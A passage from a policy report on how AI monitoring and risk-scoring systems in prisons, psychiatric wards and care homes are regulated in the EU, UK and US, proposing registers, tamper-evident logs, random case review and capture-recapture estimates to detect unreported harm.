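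Vought's memorandum lists seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing, impact assessment and human oversight, but not notifying the people affected. The 2024 memorandum it replaced required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them.

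American states have filled small parts of this gap. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires health care providers to tell patients, or their representatives, when they use AI in treatment, though only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Since 2019 Idaho has let defendants see the data and calculations behind their own pretrial risk scores, and vendors cannot withhold them as trade secrets. Michigan's prisoners would need similar access to challenge a security level, but Idaho's law does not cover prison classification.

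The UK commission heard from more than 12,000 people and found that patients want to know when AI is used in their care. It responded with a new "expectation to be informed", according to the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). An expectation is weaker than a legal duty, and a hospital could interpret it as loosely as EPUT once interpreted consent.

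### Complaints from other people

The AI Act is strongest on complaints. Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. The complainant need not be the person the AI was used on, have that person's permission or show personal harm. England's health ombudsman is much stricter about who may complain. But the market surveillance authority only has to take a complaint into account in its work, and need not decide the case or compensate anyone.

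In the United Kingdom, patients, relatives and staff can report a faulty medical device through the Yellow Card scheme, run by the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, many clinicians do not know that the scheme covers AI devices. The commission wants to improve the scheme and let the public search for a device's safety record, including adverse incidents. A patient's relative could then check whether other wards had reported the same fault.

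Under the American memorandum, people affected by an AI-enabled decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency may use an existing appeals process, which for a federal prisoner could mean the prison grievance procedure and its 20-day deadline.

### Inspection without a complaint

National authorities in the EU can open investigations on their own initiative, enter business premises and demand technical documents from vendors. They could use these powers to check a commercial product whose formula, unlike OXREC's, has not been published.

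Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also use some of this power. Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act* lists ombudsman offices, human rights institutions and child protection among the areas that Austria's designations cover. Austria's ombudsman board is also its national preventive mechanism under OPCAT. It already visits locked wards, and could get the documentation for the equipment installed there.

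The 2026 amendments changed how bodies that protect people's rights obtain documents about AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* sets the old and new wording side by side. Under the old version, these bodies could request documents directly, but only for systems on the high-risk list. They must now go through the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the documents from the vendor or operator where necessary. The new version isn't limited to the list, so it can cover medical devices. If the documents don't settle whether a high-risk system has violated somebody's rights, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

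That may help an ombudsman with no engineers, if the authority has some. It also adds a step that can delay requests, and the law's only deadlines are "without undue delay" for documents and "a reasonable time" for tests.

Public authorities, and private bodies that provide public services, must also assess how a listed system may affect people's rights before they use it. They must describe who could be harmed and how those people could complain, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. An inspector could compare this assessment with what happens in the prison. But the amendments let operators reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire, so some prisons may fill it in without learning much about their own prisoners.

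The Council of Europe recommends regular evaluation by independent experts, covering unintended as well as intended outcomes. It adds that the initial budget should include the cost of this evaluation. Otherwise, a prison service may spend its money on the software and have none left to find out whether it works.

American agencies must have an independent reviewer, but that person can work for the agency as long as they did not help develop the system. Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI and a summary of each waiver from the minimum practices. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the explicit requirement to disclose waivers is new. Congress's auditors and the agencies' inspectors general can also investigate under other laws.

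### Reporting harm and stopping a system

Vendors of high-risk systems in the EU must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if somebody has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, even if nobody is physically injured. Operators that identify a serious incident must inform the vendor and the authorities. These duties apply even if nobody complains, but somebody still has to notice the harm, connect it to the system and file the report. American hospitals often failed to do this even when rules required it.

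The UK commission proposes to rely less on single incidents. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes proposals for more regular reports on how AI devices perform, and for a process by which manufacturers report when a device's performance declines. A gradual fall in accuracy may never cause anything that people on a ward would recognise as an incident.

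Authorities in the EU can order a vendor or operator to correct a dangerous system or take it out of use, and can restrict it themselves if the company does nothing. Operators must suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it presents a risk. In the UK, the MHRA can already suspend the supply of an unsafe device, and the commission recommends stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

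In the United States, each agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices. But its chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Vought makes the same officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The officer would therefore have a conflict of interest if, for example, a prison security department said it could not operate without call monitoring.

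The Bureau of Prisons may not need a waiver for call monitoring. If an investigator listens to each flagged call before acting, the Bureau could argue that the software's flag was not a principal basis for the punishment and that the system was therefore not high-impact.

### A patient who does not know

Suppose a court has detained a patient, Marta, on a public psychiatric ward in an EU country. A sensor on her ceiling estimates her breathing and sleep time. It counts her as awake whenever she lies on her side, so it reports that she sleeps three hours a night. Her doctor takes this as a sign of relapse and twice refuses her weekend leave. Nobody has told Marta about the sensor, which looks like a smoke alarm, and she thinks the doctor dislikes her.

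The sensor is a medical device and is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so even after 2028 the Act will not require the hospital to tell Marta about it, explain its part in the decision or assess its effect on her rights. Data protection law already requires the hospital to tell her what data it collects. But if the hospital fails to do so, she is unlikely to report it, because she won't know about the collection.

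If the vendor had sold the same hardware as a way to detect anger, it would count as emotion recognition, and the hospital would have had to tell Marta about it since August 2026. From December 2027 she could also ask for an explanation. Her rights therefore depend more on the sensor's stated purpose than on how much it affects her life.

Only the parts of the Act that don't depend on her could help her. An advocate visiting another patient might notice the sensor and complain to the authority. Or the authority might test the product on its own initiative, and having a volunteer lie on one side for an hour would reveal the fault. The authority could then make the vendor correct every sensor of that model, including those in hospitals where nobody had complained. The duty to report incidents would probably not help, since two lost weekends do not look like a serious incident and neither the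 doctor nor the vendor knows that the readings are wrong.

If Marta were in a prison's hospital wing, the Council of Europe's recommendation would apply. A prison service that followed it would tell her about the sensor and have independent experts check the sensor regularly. She could not enforce the recommendation if the service ignored it.

In an American federal prison hospital, the sensor would probably count as high-impact under the federal memorandum, because it informs decisions about a patient's treatment. Staff would have to test it before use and keep checking it, which might well reveal the fault. They would not have to tell the patient about it. The memorandum would not apply in a state hospital.

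In England, the commission's proposals would give Marta a fair chance of hearing about the sensor and give her family a way to look up its record. Neither would help much if nobody had yet reported the fault. Continuous monitoring might find it, but only if somebody compared the readings with how patients slept, because a sensor that makes the same mistake every night will look stable.

### The cost of delay

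Vendors and governments object that more rules would keep useful safety tools from people who need them. The UK government set up the commission partly for this reason. In its announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, the government promised a review of technology "held back by regulatory uncertainty". The EU gave similar reasons for its postponement. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), technical standards and national approval systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

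Delay can harm residents. Suppose a fall detector would save one resident a month from a night on the floor in each of 200 care homes. A rule that delayed it by six months would result in 1,200 more such nights. But that assumes that the detector works and that staff respond to it, which did not always happen in the South Australian pilot.

Most of the delay comes from approval before sale, which is a separate requirement from the five safeguards. When a hospital installs a camera, it can tell patients the same day. Complaints, inspections, incident reports and orders to stop come later, so they need not delay a purchase, though they take staff time and money.

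The commission mainly proposes approving new AI models in stages, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a new model early, under close supervision, while the vendor collected evidence for full approval. This could work well in an outpatient clinic, where patients can complain or go elsewhere. A locked ward would be a poor place to start, because fewer of the model's mistakes would be noticed there. But a sensor tested only on people who can leave may work less well for people who cannot, so the regulator would eventually need to approve a trial on a locked ward, with someone other than the patients responsible for finding the sensor's errors.

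So far the EU has delayed the safeguards more than the tools. Lawmakers postponed the duties that go with risk scores by 16 months, and prisons there can buy and use the scores in the meantime. The objection about delay is stronger against rules that mainly produce documents. Like Oakden's accreditation, an impact assessment may reveal very little if nobody compares it with what happens on the ward, and it could delay a good product without stopping a bad one.

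## Ways to find harm when nobody reports it

Under any of those laws, Marta's sensor could keep miscounting her sleep until someone other than Marta looked for the fault. The seven measures in the table would make it more likely that someone would look. All of them already exist somewhere, mostly for other purposes, but no closed institution appears to combine them.

| Measure | Nearest real use | Tested on AI in closed institutions? |
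|---|---|---|
| Public register of systems | Dutch government algorithms | In use for a risk score, but nobody has measured whether it exposes harm |
| Tamper-evident logs | Security certificates for websites | No, only proposed |
| Random review of cases | American hospital records | No, but well tested for medical harm |
| Private interviews | Prison surveys, mental health advocates | No, but surveys are well tested for abuse |
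| Automatic reporting | Counts of deaths during arrest | No, only proposed for alerts |
| Independent tests before use | Checks of government algorithms | Rarely, and often after use has begun |
| Power to switch a system off | Regulators of medical devices | The power exists, with little or no record of use |

### A register and a log

Inspectors and advocates cannot ask about a system they have never heard of. With a public register, they could look up a ward before visiting and find each system's vendor, software version and settings, and the rooms it covers. A register could also help England's care regulator, the CQC, which does not assess or approve specific technologies. According to its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, the CQC is still considering how providers' use of AI should affect its inspections and ratings.

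A public register entry can still mislead. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* covers the risk score that had run with swapped formulas since 2018. The probation service uses the entry to explain how the tool works and states that there is "always meaningful human intervention". But the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that an internal podcast had told staff their judgement without the tool was no better than a coin toss. The service last edited the entry in December 2025, five months after the inspectors had warned its board, but did not mention the errors and left the impact assessment field empty. In May 2026, three months after the service had paused the tool, the entry still listed it as in use.

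Operators can make a register unreliable by leaving systems out or never updating it. Entries could expire after a year unless somebody renews them, and inspectors could check the register against the institution's invoices to find missing systems.

Inspectors also need to know what a system did on a particular night, which requires a log of every alert, muted alarm, staff response, change of setting and software update. To make tampering detectable, the software attaches a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the code before it. If a manager later changes an entry from "dismissed" to "attended", its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. The manager could recalculate all the codes, so the software must also send the latest one to an outside body every night. That body learns nothing about residents from the code, but can later use it to check that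 nobody has rewritten the log. Web browsers rely on public logs built in a similar way to catch false security certificates.

The log should also separate human judgement from the software's output, which the Dutch probation service failed to do. Ofsted, the inspectorate for English schools and children's homes, does this with an AI tool that drafts parts of its inspection reports. According to Ofsted's *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, inspectors must enter their judgement of a home before the tool writes anything, and must save the tool's unedited text as version 1.

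Tamper-evident logs protect entries only after the software has written them, so if a nurse presses "attended" without leaving the office, the log will preserve a false record. Staff can also unplug the device, so the software should write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, to make gaps obvious.

### Random review of cases

Some harms lead to neither a complaint nor an alert. Random review can find them because cases are chosen regardless of whether anyone suspected a problem. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* examined the records of 770 randomly chosen Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2018 and found that a quarter had suffered harm. An earlier HHS OIG report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, used the same approach and estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of harm events.

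Medical records are more likely to reveal a wrong drug dose than a wrong sensor reading. To find a fault like the one in Marta's sensor, the reviewer would have to compare the sensor's log with a separate record of the same night, such as a nurse's checks.

### Worked example: how many nights to check

Suppose a fall detector fails on 2% of nights. A randomly chosen night has a 98% chance of being free of failures, and the chance that n such nights are all free of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times. The reviewer wants that chance to be below 5%:

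(1 − 0.02)^n < 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, which is about 148.3. If a failure occurs on 2% of nights, checking 149 randomly chosen nights therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A failure on 5% of nights would require only 59 checks, but a failure on one night in a thousand would require 2,995. Random review is therefore a poor way to find a rare event such as an assault, though it works well for common faults.

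A "night" should mean one resident's night. A home with 50 residents has 18,250 of these a year, so a reviewer who checks 149 would see fewer than one in a hundred. Suppose the detector fails every night for one resident because her bed is in a blind spot. Those failures make up 2% of all resident-nights, so a sample drawn from the whole home would probably include at least one. If the reviewer checked 149 nights in a single bedroom instead, the chance of picking her bedroom would be only one in 50.

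The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If she recognises only half, she must review 299 nights. HHS OIG found that hospitals often missed harm because they defined it narrowly, so the definition should come from outside the institution. Even if the reviewer finds nothing in 149 nights, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2%, or 365 resident-nights with a failure each year in this home.

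An operator could defeat the review by choosing the nights, or by altering the records once it knew which nights the reviewer wanted. An outsider should therefore draw the nights after they have passed, when the log's codes are already off site.

### Private interviews

Some harms, such as a resident's fear of the light on a sensor, don't appear in logs, so somebody has to ask residents about them. Opt-out advocacy and confidential surveys reach many people who would never complain. Neither usually covers AI, but an advocate could add a few questions about the devices in the room.

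Staff can undermine these interviews by suggesting whom to see or staying within earshot. The advocate should choose names at random from the full list of residents. If a chosen resident does not speak, the advocate can instead watch how the resident behaves near the device.

### Worked example: estimating what everyone missed

Advocates and record reviewers will each find some harms, and the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, is best known from counting wild animals. Suppose advocates find 40 harms, record review finds 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The reviewers found 10 of the advocates' 40, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all harms, their 50 is a quarter of the total:

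40 × 50 / 10 = 200

The two lists contain 80 different harms (40 + 50 − 10), so if the estimated total of 200 is right, advocates and reviewers together missed 120. Because the lists share only 10 harms, chance could change the estimate a lot. A standard formula gives a plausible range of roughly 110 to 270 for the total.

The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that appearing on one doesn't change a harm's chance of appearing on the other. If the same harms tend to reach both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are 400 harms, 100 to residents who can talk and 300 to residents who cannot. Advocates find 40 of the 100 and none of the 300. Staff write more about residents who talk, so record review finds 25 of the 100 and 25 of the 300. About 10 harms will appear on both lists, and the formula will again give 200, which is half the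 true number.

The estimate can also be too high. If staff leave out of the records the events that residents later describe to an advocate, the overlap shrinks, and an overlap of 5 would double the estimate to 400. Confidentiality can also shrink the overlap, because a reviewer without names may not realise that two entries describe the same event.

Banks, Couzens and Planty (2015), in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, used the method to check two official lists of people killed by American police. One list had 3,620 deaths over eight years and the other had 3,385. Together they contained 5,324 different deaths. Banks and colleagues estimated that police had killed at least 7,427 people, so 28% of those deaths were on neither list. The estimate rose to 9,937 when they assumed that agencies that never reported had as many deaths as the others.

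The lists were not independent, because some states used the same reporting process for both. Banks and colleagues adjusted for this, but HRDAG, a group that applies statistics to human rights abuses, argued in its response, *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, that the true number was probably much greater. Deaths that attracted attention were more likely to reach both lists. In *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, Lum and Ball (2015) point out that families may be most afraid when the killers are state authorities such as the police.

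The same bias seems likely in a care home, where a resident whose daughter visits has a better chance of appearing on both lists than one with no visitors. An inspectorate should usually treat the result as a minimum, unless it has reason to think that staff are hiding the same cases that advocates hear about.

### Automatic reports

Deaths, restraint and ignored alerts should be reported automatically because they are too serious to leave to a manager's discretion. For example, monitoring software could count the alerts that nobody answered within ten minutes and send the total straight to the inspectorate.

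Institutions have a poor record of reporting on themselves. Besides the falls that nursing homes left out, HHS OIG (2026) cites an earlier finding that agencies caring for people at home had not accurately reported 55% of falls with major injuries. Residents often cannot report the falls themselves. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, 63% of the nursing home residents who had serious falls were cognitively impaired. Hospital bills revealed the missing falls in both settings.

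Looking for cases beyond official reports also improved the American count of deaths during arrest. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had relied on voluntary reports from states. When it began searching the web for possible deaths and asking states to confirm them, recorded killings by police rose from an average of 406 a year to 496 in 2009 and 689 in 2011. Banks and colleagues estimate that the 2011 count included 69% of these killings, compared with about half over the whole period. An inspectorate could similarly check residents' deaths and emergency visits against the AI system's log.

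A database of AI incidents is less useful for discovering harm. One entry, OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026), is dated the day the inspectors published their findings, almost eight years after the fault began.

Deaths are hard to hide, but staff decide what to record as restraint, and at Oakden they shut residents away without calling it seclusion. Staff can also reduce the number of ignored alerts by muting the alarm or raising its threshold, so the automatic report should include muted hours and changes to the alarm's settings. An inspectorate that received every ignored alert from a system as noisy as South Australia's would soon stop reading them. Weekly rates for each home would be easier to handle, and the inspectorate should phone a home if its alerts suddenly fall to zero or rise sharply.

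### Tests before use

OXREC's developers had tested it on Dutch data before the probation service began using it. They measured how often a person who went on to reoffend had a higher score than one who did not, where 50% is no better than chance. The figure was 75% in Sweden, where they had built the formula, and 68% in the Netherlands. The inspectorate classes the Dutch figure as limited. Some of the difference may be because the Swedish data counted only paid work as employment, while the Dutch probation service also counted volunteering and looking after one's children. The service also gave staff no way to enter a severe mental illness, so the software scored everyone as if they had none.

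The developers had tested the published formula, but probation officers used a program in which somebody had swapped two formulas. Someone could have caught this with very little effort by inventing ten people, working out their scores by hand from the scientific paper, and typing their details into the program to see if the scores matched. The inspectors now recommend checking the software after every change.

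*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) reports that two organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them could not independently verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly. A care home that buys a fall detector is probably no better able to check that it works.

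An outside tester should try a ward device under the ward's lighting and settings, with volunteers who move as residents do and sometimes lie on their side. A vendor could make the results outdated by updating the device a month later, so approval should cover a single version, and the log should record which version is running.

### A body that can switch the system off

Finding a fault does not help residents while the system keeps running. The Dutch inspectors warned the probation service's board in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OXREC on 12 February 2026, about seven months after the warning. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that the tool was used about 44,000 times a year. At that rate, staff used it roughly 25,000 times in those seven months, though some of those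 uses were after the correction. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the service could not rule out that the tool had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought this very unlikely.

The inspectors could only recommend a pause. They considered it logical to suspend OXREC if the service could not repair it soon, but the service had told them that a suspension would seriously disrupt its work. During the pause, probation officers kept writing advice, using a structured questionnaire and checks by a colleague. According to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), it took time to prepare carefully for a responsible pause. The service could have prepared for one in 2018, when it introduced the tool.

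Under a better arrangement, each register entry would name the body that can stop the system. That body could order a short stop as soon as it had evidence of serious risk, then decide within, say, two weeks whether to extend it. The body would also set out what the operator must prove before restarting the system. European and British regulators already have much of the legal power to do this, but the two-week limit and the named body are proposals.

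Turning off a system can also hurt residents. If a ward has cut its night checks since installing a camera, an order to turn off the camera must also require staff to resume the checks. Sometimes a partial stop is enough. For example, Marta's hospital could ignore the sleep readings and keep the breathing alarm.

If an operator loses the ability to work without the system, stopping its use can become almost impossible. To prevent this, a ward could run without the system one night a month, with extra staff, and write down what goes wrong.

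### AI for inspectors

Given the files, a language model could probably have quickly spotted the pasted comments and contradictory notes at Oakden. English inspectorates have begun to use AI, but so far mainly to save time on paperwork.

Ofsted's *Survey Summarisation Tool* describes the use that comes closest to finding harm. The tool uses a small OpenAI model to summarise written comments from parents of state school pupils and from college students, and flag possible safeguarding concerns. Ofsted tested it on 800 invented comments and then on real surveys with up to 316 responses each. It planned to try the tool alongside 20 to 30 inspections in summer 2026. A quality assurance inspector would read the responses before using the tool, and the lead inspector would not see its output.

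Ofsted recognises that the tool might overlook a serious comment and that inspectors might trust it anyway, so an inspector still has to read every response. This precaution is sensible but limits the time saved. Ofsted's account of the tests includes no figure for missed concerns. Ofsted also turns off some of the tool's functions when there are too few responses, to stop the model from elaborating on them, so the tool may be of little use in a children's home with six residents.

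The CQC received more than £480,000 for an eight-month project, due to end in May 2026, on software that transcribes conversations during inspections. The CQC hoped to cut paperwork and gather better evidence. A transcript would preserve a resident's exact words, but some residents will say less in front of a recorder. Inspectors should be ready to turn it off.

Another CQC tool, described in CQC's *Relativity Active Learning*, uses machine learning to search large collections of documents when a public inquiry asks for evidence. An inspectorate could search care records in a similar way before any scandal. To check the search, a person could read 149 records drawn at random from those the software had rejected as irrelevant. If 2% of all the rejected records described harm, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

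Staff who learn that inspectors' software looks for copied comments can ask a chatbot to word each one differently. Inspectors would then have to check whether the events in the notes happened.

### AI that helps residents complain

Outside closed institutions, AI already seems to be leading more people to complain. The European Ombudsman (2026) handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from the year before, and believes this is partly because AI tools suggest the office to people. Inquiries rose by only 19%. Residents without access to a chatbot could therefore face a longer queue.

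AI may be especially useful to people who find formal letters difficult. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates the share of complaints to the US consumer finance regulator that contained AI-written text. In cities in late 2024, the share was 21.4% in areas with less education and 17.8% in other areas. AI can also introduce errors, and the Queensland Ombudsman advises on this in *Risks to be aware of when using AI for complaints* (2026).

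Prisoners have far less access. *My Dad Is in Prison. Here's Why I Built an AI Chatbot* (Jones, 2026) describes how Jones, a technology analyst, built the chatbot Nova for his father, who is in prison in Missouri. Prisoners can call Nova or message it from a tablet supplied by Securus, the prison phone company. Jones warns them not to rely on it for legal advice, but people with no lawyer may do so anyway. Noel, who is in prison, asked Nova about bankruptcy, and the ten-minute call ended before Nova finished answering (Noel, 2026).

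Some prisoners in Tennessee use chatbots on smuggled phones. Filter's *AI Chatbots Bring Unexpected Business Boom to Jailhouse Lawyers* (2026) reports that eight men brought AI-written text in one week to a jailhouse lawyer, a prisoner who drafts legal papers for others. He can check the text for mistakes, but a man who used a forbidden phone takes a risk by showing it to him. None of these accounts measures whether AI helped anyone win a complaint.

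The greatest danger is that the operator reads what the resident writes. CJTTEC's *Tablet Programs in Corrections* reports that prisons in more than 30 American states use tablets, and it describes grievance forms on the tablets and tools that flag keywords in messages. If a prisoner asks a chatbot on that system how to report an officer, the officer's colleagues could find out before the prisoner has filed anything.

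A safer assistant would run on a device that an advocate brings and takes away, with no connection to the institution's network. It could ask short questions, read the draft complaint aloud and send it only if the resident agrees. It should keep her own words beside the polished version, in case staff argue that the complaint is not hers. A person with advanced dementia would gain very little from it. This is still a proposal. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Justice Chatbots* lists even ordinary public chatbots about legal rights as an idea the ministry is still scanning.

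### Cost, surveillance and paperwork

Checking 149 nights at ten minutes each takes about 25 hours. At £40 an hour (an invented figure), that costs around £1,000, or 3% of what Oxevision costs on an average ward for a year. An inspectorate could make the check much cheaper per home by spreading the 149 nights over every home that uses the same product. That would find a common fault in the product but would probably miss a bad setting in one home.

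Acting on what the reviewers find would cost more. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* already describes record demand, and random reviews would add cases. If money is short, inspectorates should probably start with systems that affect a resident's liberty or run in bedrooms.

The measures could also add to the surveillance they are meant to control. Most of the log can describe the device and the staff's response to it, without video or clinical detail. Automatic reports can give totals without names. If a reviewer needs footage, the resident should be able to refuse, even though refusals make the sample less representative. Prison investigators should have no access to what reviewers collect, or residents would have a new reason to keep quiet. Carers can also fairly object that a log of their response times could easily become a disciplinary tool.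 If it did, more of them would press "attended" without leaving the office.

Paper compliance is harder to prevent, because an operator could complete the register, keep an intact log and file every report without anyone finding a fault. An inspectorate could test the whole system by staging harm. Suppose an outsider stages ten falls on a ward over a year, without warning the night staff, and counts how many appear in the log and in the weekly figures. If only three do, the ward is probably missing many real falls as well. The inspectorate would need an extra carer on duty each time, so that no resident went without help while staff responded to the staged fall.
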